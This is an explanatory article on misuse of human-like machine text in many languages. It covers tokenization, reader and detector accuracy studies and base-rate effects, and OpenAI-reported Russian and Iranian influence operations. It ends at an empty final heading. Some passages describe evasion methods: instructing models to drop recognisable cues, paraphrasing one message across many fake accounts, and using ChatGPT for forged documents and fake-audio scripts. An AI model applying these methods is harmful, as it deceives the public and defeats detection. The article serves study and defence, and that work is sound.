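# Misuse of human-like machine text in many languages: disinformation, fraud and the limits of detection

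## What human-like text in many languages changes, and the terms needed to judge it

Machine-generated text is text worded mainly by a language model, a program that has learned from large collections of writing to predict how a text continues. Systems built on such models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, now write articles, letters and chat messages in dozens of languages, and much of it passes for human writing. Many people find these systems useful, and some use them for propaganda or fraud. Deceiving the public of another country used to require writers who knew its language, but a model can now do part of that work. How much difference this makes depends on the language and the kind of abuse.

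Much writing is mixed text, meaning that a person wrote it and a model then polished, expanded, shortened or translated it, or the reverse. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. Human-like text here means machine-generated text that readers or detectors have trouble telling from human writing. Readers and detectors pick up different things, so one can identify text that the other misses.

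### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, write the step as y<sub>t</sub> ~ P(y<sub>t</sub> | Y<sub>t−1</sub>, X), where X is the input, Y<sub>t−1</sub> is the output so far and y<sub>t</sub> is the next token. Always taking the most probable token produces monotonous text, so most systems draw at random among the likely ones, which also means one request can yield a thousand differently worded messages.

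A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Typically the developer trains it on example answers, has people rate its output, and adjusts it towards what the raters liked.

Post-training also leaves a recognisable style. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3 roughly the first 500 words of thousands of English texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate, and the word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The Llama 3 base models stayed close to human rates, but their post-trained versions did not. Those models are now old, but Milička, Marklová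 and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar comparison on 16 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Most differed from the human originals in the same directions, and newer or larger models were not reliably closer to human style.

Programs can exploit this. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a detector that classified a base model's text with 97.33% accuracy and the text of some post-trained variants with no errors. In these tests, the post-training that makes a model convenient to use also made its text easier to detect.

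### Why quality differs between languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing models. English, at the other extreme, made up 93% of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and French came second at 1.8%, according to figures that Milička and colleagues cite. Website languages give a rough idea of what text is available today. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify, Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%. Most of the world's languages have much smaller shares.

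Splitting words into tokens adds to the imbalance. Developers build the token vocabulary from frequent sequences of characters, so a common English word tends to get its own token while a Czech word is split into several. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counted about 1.3 tokens per English word and 1.7 per German word with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Czech and Polish ranged from 2.2 to 3.7. Using more tokens for the same content raises costs and reduces how much a model learns per training step. Newer vocabularies have closed much of the gap for some languages. A token covered 1.7 bytes of Hindi text in GPT-2 (2019) and 9.3 bytes in Google's Gemma 3 (2025). Gubler warns against reading much into comparisons across languages, because scripts differ in how they encode characters and separate words. Gubler also did not test whether these counts predict the quality of the output. *Language-Specific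 Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this, finding that the choice of tokenizer affected prediction accuracy least in high-resource languages. However, the 31 languages in that study also differ in script, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

Post-training needs example answers from native speakers, but for most languages nobody has collected them, so developers usually machine-translate English ones. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects fluency in Norwegian, a language with about five million speakers. They trained one base model in two ways and asked five native speakers which output was more fluent, meaning natural, grammatical and easy to read, regardless of accuracy. In 67.5% of comparisons, the raters preferred the version that had never been trained on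 translated answers.

The same shortage affects testing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that only about a fifth of the test data sets for the least-resourced languages include native data, and the rest rely heavily on translation. Models are also poor substitutes for human judges. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of native-like quality in 47 language varieties and found that model judges did worse than the human annotators. *M-GATE* (2026) found that, even in languages they translate competently, models were near chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical and tended to accept ungrammatical sentences.

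*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) measures the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Models translated English passages through a chain of four languages and back into English, and another model scored how much of the meaning survived. With the best system, Gemini-3-Flash, 97.0% of passages passed on the high-resource chains and 59.2% on the low-resource ones. The runner-up on the low-resource chains, Gemma-4-31B, reached 32.0%. One poor translation can ruin the result for a whole chain, so the figures don't show how well a model handles any single language. They also measure meaning more than naturalness, since an awkward sentence in an intermediate language can still come back as good English.

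In the Czech half of the test by Milička and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, differed from human writing in style about as much as the worst models did in English. The researchers also found no base model that worked properly in Czech. A result in English therefore needs a fresh test before anyone applies it to Czech, let alone to Amharic or Guarani.

### Kinds of abuse

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, such as a forged "leaked" letter from a ministry. Misinformation is false content that people share without harmful intent, as when a reader believes the forged letter and forwards it to friends. The European Commission distinguishes the two by intent, which does not show in the wording, since the forger and the reader may post identical text.

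An influence operation is an organised, covert effort to sway a public, whether or not each statement in it is false. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, notes that the EU's diplomatic service has its own term for this kind of manipulation by states, defined mainly by what the actors do and only secondarily by the content. A case from October 2026 shows why checking the content may not be enough. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. Its local staff seemingly did not know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their own original research. Many of those articles could have passed both a fact-check and a detector of machine-written text.

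Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, such as the same advertisement posted under ten thousand videos. Fraud is deception for money or something else of value. The standard example is a phishing message, which poses as a bank or a delivery firm to obtain a password or a payment. Spam is profitable only in volume, so spammers benefit more from cheaper text than from better text. Quality matters more in fraud, where a single convincing message can be enough.

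### Can a reader tell, can a detector tell, does the abuser gain?

Whether readers can tell machine text from human writing, whether a program can detect it, and whether it changes what readers do are three separate questions, but people often use evidence on one to answer another. An experiment in which readers mistake machine text for human writing answers only the first question, and only for those readers, that model and that language.

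Suppose a fraudster posing as a parcel company uses a model to write a text message in fluent Polish asking for a small customs fee. The recipient is expecting a parcel, notices nothing odd and pays. A detector would have flagged the message, but neither the recipient nor the phone company ran one.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release (of a model, a method or a data set) adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It is the relevant measure because a fraudster who makes money using a model might have deceived the same victim with a clumsy template. Marginal risk can therefore be close to zero even where the total harm is large.

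The answers can also differ in other ways. A native speaker of Amharic may recognise a machine text from its stiff first sentence, while a detector trained on English fails to flag it. Using a detector on a language it wasn't trained on is called cross-lingual transfer, and it may or may not work. Thousands of comments may also get past both readers and detectors but achieve nothing because hardly anyone sees them. Distribution mattered in the operations of October 2026. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that stories planted in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

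The term "a reader" also covers people who differ widely in how well they recognize machine text. In Wu and colleagues' summary of experiments up to 2023, human judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, people who use AI writing tools heavily can be quite accurate.

### Counting a detector's errors

A detector returns a score, and its user sets a threshold above which a text counts as flagged. Take 100 texts, of which a model generated 10 and people wrote 90, and a detector with these results:

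| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Human-written | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

In this example, a detector checks 100 texts, of which 10 are machine-generated and 90 are human-written, and flags 9 of each. The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that it flags, which is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, which is 10%. The base rate is the share of machine-generated texts among all the texts examined, which is also 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, and it is only 50%, because 9 of the 18 flagged texts are human-written.

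Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. On 50 machine-generated and 50 human texts, the same detector would flag 45 of the machine texts and 5 of the human ones, for a precision of 90%. The effect is just as large with real error rates. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, a classifier misclassified 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-generated. Their test collection had six machine texts for every human one, so precision was about 98%. In the earlier mix of 10 machine and 90 human texts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 52%.

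Researchers often report AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. The texts in the table form 900 such pairs (10 times 90), so if the machine text has the higher score in 855 of them, AUROC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still have an unacceptable false positive rate at the threshold in use, so a newsroom or platform needs both figures.

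The table has no row for mixed text. Wu and colleagues define detection as a yes-or-no task, with 1 for text from a model and 0 for text from a person. A Czech journalist's article that a model has translated into English fits neither value well. It is worth checking how the testers labelled such texts before quoting any error rate.

### Two ways to trace a text, and the order of the tasks

Machine text can be traced by detecting it afterwards from the wording alone, or by marking it at the source with a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a holder of the key can test for. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way …*, describes the main weakness of each method. Detectors trained on examples lose accuracy on text unlike those examples, and new models keep appearing. Watermarks need the cooperation of the company that runs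 the model and cover only text generated with the watermark switched on.

It makes sense for someone who has to judge a case or set a policy to measure first whether readers can tell machine text from human text in the language concerned. The next step is to assess what abusers gain, first in influence campaigns and then in fraud, because that determines how much effort detection deserves. After that, they can choose a detector, test it in that language, read its results against a realistic base rate, and ask how far improvements in generation will weaken it. They can then consider marking generated text at the source. Researchers whose own work makes generated text more human-like must also decide how to publish it.

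## Measuring whether readers can tell machine text from human text

To test whether readers can tell machine text from human text, researchers collect texts whose origin they know, ask people which ones a machine generated, and count the correct answers. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing gives 50% on average. Published scores range from 28% to 100%, and scores for text from OpenAI's GPT-4o alone range from about 50% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up their tests, so a score means little without a description of the set-up.

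### Choices that change the score

A tester can show readers one text at a time or a human text next to a machine text. A single text requires an absolute judgement, as in ordinary reading. A pair is easier because the reader only has to decide which text looks more like machine output. Accuracy on pairs measures the reader's AUROC. The standard model of such choices assumes that a reader's impressions of human and machine texts follow two normal distributions of equal width, whose means lie d′ standard deviations apart. Expected accuracy is then Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, a reader who scores 87.6% on pairs would score about 79% on single texts.

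Asking readers whether a text came from a machine also affects how well they can tell. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, including a small experiment in which 21 women judged whether they had been chatting with a person or a program. They were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI, and 52% if they did not. Most reader tests give this warning by asking about the source, so they probably overstate what an unsuspecting person notices.

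The choice of readers can matter even more. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues with GPT-3.5, in which frequent users of language models averaged above 90% accuracy, while people with little experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired frequent users to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, some written by people and the others by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on one article. Knowing the subject is not enough, since experienced oral surgeons in Ramos's review identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time.

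A study that shows readers labelled examples first, or tells them after each answer whether they were right, tests learning rather than existing skill. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of feedback on 254 native Czech speakers. Each saw 17 pairs of unformatted passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. Readers chose correctly in 55.4% of pairs without feedback and in 65.1% with it, and only the feedback group improved as it went along. Readers without feedback tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, and they did worse than chance when they felt most certain. An editor's confident judgement about whether a text is machine-written is therefore poor evidence unless someone has checked that editor's earlier judgements.

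Readers can sometimes tell human from machine text by its layout. Human texts often come from web pages or PDF files, and extraction leaves odd line breaks or removes paragraph breaks, while machine texts are cleanly formatted. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that four formatting features alone separated human from machine texts in scientific benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.996. People can use the same cues. Unless readers would see the original layout in practice, a fair test formats line breaks, headings and quotation marks the same way in both kinds of text.

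Testers also have to decide how to label mixed text. Texts that change author partway through are especially hard to judge. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites an experiment by Dugan and colleagues in which readers found the exact sentence where a machine took over in 23.4% of cases, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

The last choice is how many readers and how many texts to use. For n independent judgements with accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), so 80% accuracy on 300 judgements has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. If one person made all 300 judgements, that margin applies only to that person's accuracy on similar texts. Ramos therefore calculated margins from the number of raters. This method errs towards wide intervals, since the interval for two raters with perfect scores reaches down to about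 34%. A test of a newsroom's three specialists can use few readers and many texts, but a test of the public needs many readers.

### A test in nine languages

Wang and colleagues looked for the upper limit of people's ability to tell machine text from human text. They took human texts from 16 data sets in nine languages and generated machine counterparts with 11 models, mainly GPT-4o but also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and several models built for one language. The 19 readers were native speakers, all students or researchers who work with language models. Their average accuracy over 8,778 items was 87.6%.

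The table gives the results by language and genre. The last column shows a second round, in which the models were told to write less recognisably. A dash means the researchers did not measure accuracy again.

| Texts | Form of test | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers on the Zhihu question site | Pair | 98–100% | 94.3% |
| Chinese student essays | Pair, two or four answer options | 97–98% | – |
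| Chinese government reports | One human text among three | 97.2% | – |
| English summaries of peer reviews | Pair | 99.8% | – |
| Russian news | Pair | 100% | 86.5% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single text | 80% | 69% |
| Italian news, GPT-4o | Pair | 100% | 85% |
| Italian news, Llama 3.1 405B | Pair | 99.7% | 84% |
| Italian news, Anita (an Italian Llama) | Pair | 88% | 81% |
| Arabic news, SANAD collection | Pair | 100% | 66% |
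| Arabic news, Youm7 newspaper | Pair | 92.7% | 52% |
| Arabic article summaries | Pair | 82% | 63% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | Single text | 50.1% | – |
| Hindi news | Pair | 85.2% | 66% |
| Japanese news | Pair | 86.4% or 62% | 86% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pair | 79.7% | – |
| Vietnamese news summaries | Pair | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pair | 50.7% | 47.3% |

The Japanese row has two figures because the paper gives 86.4% in its main results and 62% in its detailed account. The average seems to use the lower figure. The 21 published results average 87.6% if Japanese is counted as 62%, and 88.8% if it is counted as 86.4%.

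Most of these results show what skilled readers can do under good conditions. In 18 of the 21 results, readers judged texts in pairs, and in ten they had seen labelled examples first. Each batch usually held one genre from one or two models, so a reader could learn a model's patterns. The Italian reader was confident after two or three examples, because the models put the headline between asterisks and always named the city first. Someone who receives a single suspicious message has no batch to learn from. Sixteen of the 21 results depend on one reader each, so they are weak evidence about native speakers in general.

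Even these readers could not reliably tell machine text from human text on two of the data sets, Vietnamese Wikipedia and Arabic tweets. The researchers think that GPT-4o had learned the Vietnamese genre from Wikipedia itself, which makes up much of the available training text in smaller languages. Accuracy on Vietnamese news summaries was 80.3%, so the table does not support a ranking of languages. The Arabic tweets were short, and the reader saw them one at a time.

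The tweet result also shows why a tester should report both kinds of error. Two-thirds of the tweets were machine-generated, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The reader recognised 64% of the human tweets, which implies about 43% of the machine ones. With equal numbers of each, the reader's accuracy would be roughly 54%, slightly better than the published 50.1% but still of little use.

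### Five cues that gave the machine away

The readers described what they had relied on, and Wang and colleagues condensed the answers into five cues:

- Human texts were more concrete, with exact dates, figures, sources and the names of ordinary people, where the models stayed general.
- Machine texts lacked cultural detail, such as the idioms and Urdu vocabulary of Hindi journalism or local references in Kazakh.
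- Human texts varied in length, structure and mood, while machine texts followed a formula and stayed neutral or cheerful.
- Machine texts had tidy formatting, with bullet points and headings, whereas human texts had typing errors and irregular spacing.
- Machine texts in other languages sometimes contained stray English, or Chinese and Korean words in Japanese.

None of these cues works everywhere. In one collection of Arabic news, the human-written articles contained English terms, while the machine-written ones were entirely in Arabic. In the Arabic summaries, the machine-written versions were more informative.

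Formatting is the weakest of the five, because differences in it may come from how the researchers collected the human texts. The reader of the Youm7 articles relied mainly on paragraph breaks, which the machine versions had and the human ones lacked. For Japanese, the researchers removed obvious formatting from both the human and machine texts, which may partly explain the low figure of 62%, if that figure is correct.

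### Asking the models to avoid the cues

Wang and colleagues then had the readers write new instructions asking the models, in general terms, to avoid these habits. The same readers judged the new texts, and their accuracy averaged 72.5% on what the paper counts as 13 data sets, with the Italian news counted three times, once per model. The first-round average of 87.6% covers all 16 data sets, but the two averages are reasonably comparable because the 13 results with a second-round figure averaged about 88% in the first round (or 86% with the lower Japanese figure).

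The new instructions had an uneven effect. Readers' accuracy fell to chance on Youm7 news but stayed above 80% on Russian and Italian news. Accuracy on Japanese text either hardly changed or rose, depending on which first-round figure is right. The average also leaves out several data sets on which the new instructions might have had less effect. For the English review summaries, a reader judged the gap between machine and human text fully closed in only 2 of 200 cases.

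Accuracy might have fallen further with other readers, because these readers had written the instructions themselves and knew what the instructions were meant to hide. They also needed more samples than before. In the Italian news, some new patterns became noticeable only after 100 or 200 samples, such as how rarely the models used the passive, which Italian journalists use often. Russian summaries kept citing the same invented-sounding names, "Smith" and "Jones". Cultural knowledge was hard to add through instructions. When asked in Kazakh about Stephen King's *It*, GPT-4o attributed the novel to a prominent Kazakh author and made up a plot.

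Nineteen of 26 automatic detection methods were also less accurate on the new texts. The researchers released those texts along with the originals, which carries its own risks. The second round shows the limits of teaching readers a fixed list of cues. Such a list can help readers spot careless machine text, but a user can remove many of the listed features by asking the model to leave them out.

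### Which text readers prefer

Ten of the readers also chose which version they preferred in six data sets: the human text, the original machine text, the machine text with new instructions, or none of these. They picked the human text in about half of the cases. Those who could identify the source generally preferred the human version, while those who could not tended to prefer machine text. In the Russian and Arabic summaries and the Arabic tweets, where accuracy had been medium or low, the readers chose a machine version at least two-thirds of the time.

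A reader choosing at random would also pick a machine version two-thirds of the time, because two of the three texts on offer were machine-generated. The data sets with low accuracy differed in genre from those with high accuracy, so it is hard to attribute the preference to uncertainty about the source. The result is still good evidence that readers who cannot recognise machine text do not penalise it much.

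Readers preferred some of the machine text to human writing. For emotional questions on Zhihu, three of four readers preferred the machine's answers, partly because some human answers were mean-spirited. Literary tests give similar but rather weak results. In Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), 20 people rated two stories generated with GPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia without being told which was which, and they rated the machine stories slightly higher.

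Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect how much they like it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports on a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which readers liked AI stories more than human ones, especially when they mistakenly thought a person had written them. In a Hungarian study with 576 readers, Szabó and colleagues found that people preferred the texts they believed to be human. A label or rumour about a text's origin can therefore change how readers receive the same text.

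### Why other tests find readers close to chance

In most older studies, readers did worse than Wang and colleagues found. Trained readers recognised GPT-2 text 71% of the time, but with GPT-3 text, untrained readers' accuracy fell to about 50%, and training raised it only to about 55%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions, such as dating or job profiles, with 50–52% accuracy. Moreno, Névéol and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Human Identification of Automatically Generated Text*, found that readers could not clearly identify ChatGPT's French and English text either.

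The more recent *TURING* study (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) falls in between, with an accuracy of about 59%. It collected 9,164 judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by humans, in ten genres, and analysed the 7,943 judgements that passed quality checks. Readers did better with structured, factual formats and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Practice added only 0.1–0.2%. Two automatic tools reached 88%. The abstract doesn't specify the language or the models, so applying the 59% to a particular case would require checking the full paper for both.

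Differences between models explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because GPT-4o appears at both ends of the range. Differences between readers are a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues and Russell and colleagues recruited people who handle machine text all the time, and Guo and colleagues found a gap of about 40 points between such people and novices. However, using AI a lot may not be enough. In the Czech experiment, people who used AI more often were no more accurate, perhaps because there is little to recognise in 100 words without formatting.

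Length and layout probably account for much of the remaining gap. The Czech readers were native speakers and also judged texts in pairs, but their passages were short and clean, and without feedback they scored more than 30 points below the average of Wang and colleagues' readers. No experiment has varied expertise, length and layout together, so nobody knows how many points each contributes.

Some near-chance results are also weaker than they look. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude from 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people that readers cannot tell human and machine text apart, whichever of six older models (including GPT-4o) produced the machine text. But about 98% of the news fragments were machine-generated, which would leave only about 46 judgements of human text. The reported numbers are inconsistent too, since the stated minimum of five judgements per participant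 would give more than 5,000 in total. The study's separate questions about whether a text came from a machine and whether it was true are still worth copying, because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not fake news.

Scores well below 50% suggest that readers hold a mistaken belief or tend to favour one answer. Ramos lists a test in which 20 university instructors recognised machine translations from English into Arabic only 28% of the time. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey in which participants correctly identified 31.5% of human texts, although a statistical analysis of style separated the same material with 99.8% accuracy. The texts therefore contained signs of their origin, which readers missed or took as evidence of the opposite origin. The survey figure covers only human texts, so it may partly reflect a tendency to suspect every text of being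 machine-written.

Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at telling machine text from human text, and for ordinary readers that seems right. Of the review's 24 results on text, only two were clearly above chance by its strict method, one of them the Hungarian study at 66%. A reasonable starting estimate for the share of the public who would notice a machine-generated article is about 50–65%, or lower if nobody has warned them. The figures near 90% are more relevant to whether a newsroom could rely on a few practised native speakers who read many texts from the same suspected source. Such readers might do very well, but it would be wise to test them first on texts of known origin.

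### Readers and the models of 2026

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The newest model tested on human readers seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. SmarterX, an AI consultancy, describes a New York Times quiz that compared the model's passages with ones by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and other well-known authors. More than 86,000 people took part, 54% preferred the machine passages, and readers struggled to tell the two apart consistently. Critics objected that a few sentences out of context are no test of literature. The quiz was also in English and open to anyone who chose to take it.

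For models released in 2026, there appears to be no published test with human readers in any of Wang and colleagues' nine languages, or in Czech or Hungarian. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges instead, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer behind 98% of texts from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Text from recent models evidently still has recognisable habits, at least to an AI judge. Whether people notice them is unknown, and a score from 2024 could now be too high or too low, since models improve and readers gain experience. Anyone who needs an answer for, say, Vietnamese news in 2026 will have to run a new test. Showing the relevant readers a few hundred texts, one at a time and with the layout removed, would be a better guide than any of the older averages.

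## Judging what fluent machine text adds to an influence campaign

The value of fluent machine text to an influence campaign depends on how much of the campaign's work is writing. A campaign has to choose a message, put it into the target language, invent people to voice it, find outlets to publish it, reach an audience and provoke a response. Fluent text saves a lot of labour at some of these steps and very little at others.

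### Which steps depend on writing

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that targeted the 2016 US election, employed about 400 people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), it published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is two or three items per person per week, so writing was probably a small part of the job.

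Choosing a message takes knowledge of local political disputes. Decode39's *Russia’s AI influence playbook reaches Italy* (2026) describes Russian material that portrayed Italy as a hostage of the EU, the euro and NATO, subjects Italians were already arguing about. A model can adapt such a theme to several countries, but an operator still has to find a theme that people care about.

Models save operators the most work in translation. An operator can write a prompt in Russian or Persian and have a usable English post seconds later. Models also make long texts easier to produce. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably belonging to people in China, that used ChatGPT to write Spanish news articles, which Latin American sites then published. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben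 Nimmo, who knew of no earlier Chinese operation that had done this. Some of the articles ran as sponsored content, so the operators may simply have paid for the space.

A fake persona needs a biography, a consistent voice and preferably other accounts to talk to. KPBS (2025) describes an operation called Sneer Review that generated both posts and the replies to them. Fake accounts are also useful for repeating a message, because people tend to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes how campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts. Anyone can find identical copies with a search engine, but a model's paraphrases are harder to link to each other.

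A campaign's own website needs a steady flow of new articles to look like a real outlet, and a model can supply them cheaply. At an independent outlet, the quality of the text matters more than the quantity because editors may reject a clumsy article.

A model helps least with distribution. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people credibly. OpenAI's cases of February 2026, which Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* summarises, fit this. They include a campaign that spread posts in several languages about the arrest of a Russian in Argentina. Engagement depended largely on the accounts' size and reach, whether or not AI had written the posts.

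OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign scores 1 if it stayed within one community or platform, and 6 if it triggered a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. It scores 4 if a story crossed into the mainstream press, and 5 if prominent people took it up. None of the five operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 scored above 2. Because the scale measures spread, a campaign can score high even if few people believe it.

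### A Russian front organisation in Latin America

In October 2026 OpenAI reported its first operation at level 5. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. This was the front organisation with the unwitting local staff. The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

The operators prompted ChatGPT mostly in Russian and targeted audiences in countries such as Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Most of the text it produced for them was reports to their superiors. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they also used it to translate and edit material, and to produce forged "leaked" documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. People did the rest of the work, with local staff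 doing the centre's research and the Russians deciding on wages, hiring and firing.

Several of the fakes spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, lists a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine, a claim the outlet Lupa Media debunked. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

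The case that spread furthest began in Peru. NPR reports that the operatives, by their own account, posed as a regional education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

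It is hard to say how much of this depended on fluent text. A message from a Peruvian authority has to be in convincing official Spanish, and so does a forged document. But Russian services could hire Spanish speakers long before 2022, and what reached Poland was news of a real school event. OpenAI compared the front organisation to a Russian operation of 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet. Antoniuk quotes the company as saying that the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

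Using ChatGPT probably hurt the operators more than it helped them. OpenAI concluded that they controlled the centre because their reports discussed pay and staffing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. The reports are unreliable evidence of success because OpenAI found that the operatives had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Only the effects that outsiders confirmed should count.

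### Iranian bylines in independent outlets

The Iranian operation in the same report is better evidence that fluency can matter. Its operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used it to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and generate comments in English and Persian, mostly about the war between the US and Iran. They ran at least seven fake journalist personas, and OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026.

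That is only six or seven articles a month, which one competent writer could manage, so the operators gained little from the model's speed. They benefited instead from its English, which editors accepted. Linvill said that the model helped them write text that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. The operators asked ChatGPT to polish some of the articles, so they had presumably drafted those themselves, which makes them mixed text.

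One persona posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without an editor's prior review. NBC News found, however, that the Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

OpenAI rated the operation a 4. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is the largest audience it could offer, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The generated social media comments also did poorly. The operators got past editors, but there is little sign that they influenced readers. To stop similar contributors, editors would do better to check who the author is, for instance by video call or by contacting a previous employer, than to study the prose.

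### A think tank made of copied articles

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a campaign whose operators hardly used a model for their main product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" rated Russia highly and Western countries poorly.

The operators prompted in Russian and asked mostly for English comments that promoted the institute and gave no sign that a Russian had written them. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong academic's name. Copying real scholarship gave the operators expert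 writing for free.

Other parts of the campaign were surprisingly clumsy, so operators with access to ChatGPT evidently do not always use it to write good English. One article called Germany's former governing coalition "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the phrase was probably a literal machine translation. A Telegram channel posing as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

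Most of the social media posts got few views, and the institute's accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of level 3, which means activity on several platforms with some sign of reaching real audiences. Its investigators traced the generated posts to the website. An outsider could have exposed the institute by sending a few emails to the experts it listed. They included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute.

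### One site before and after it adopted AI

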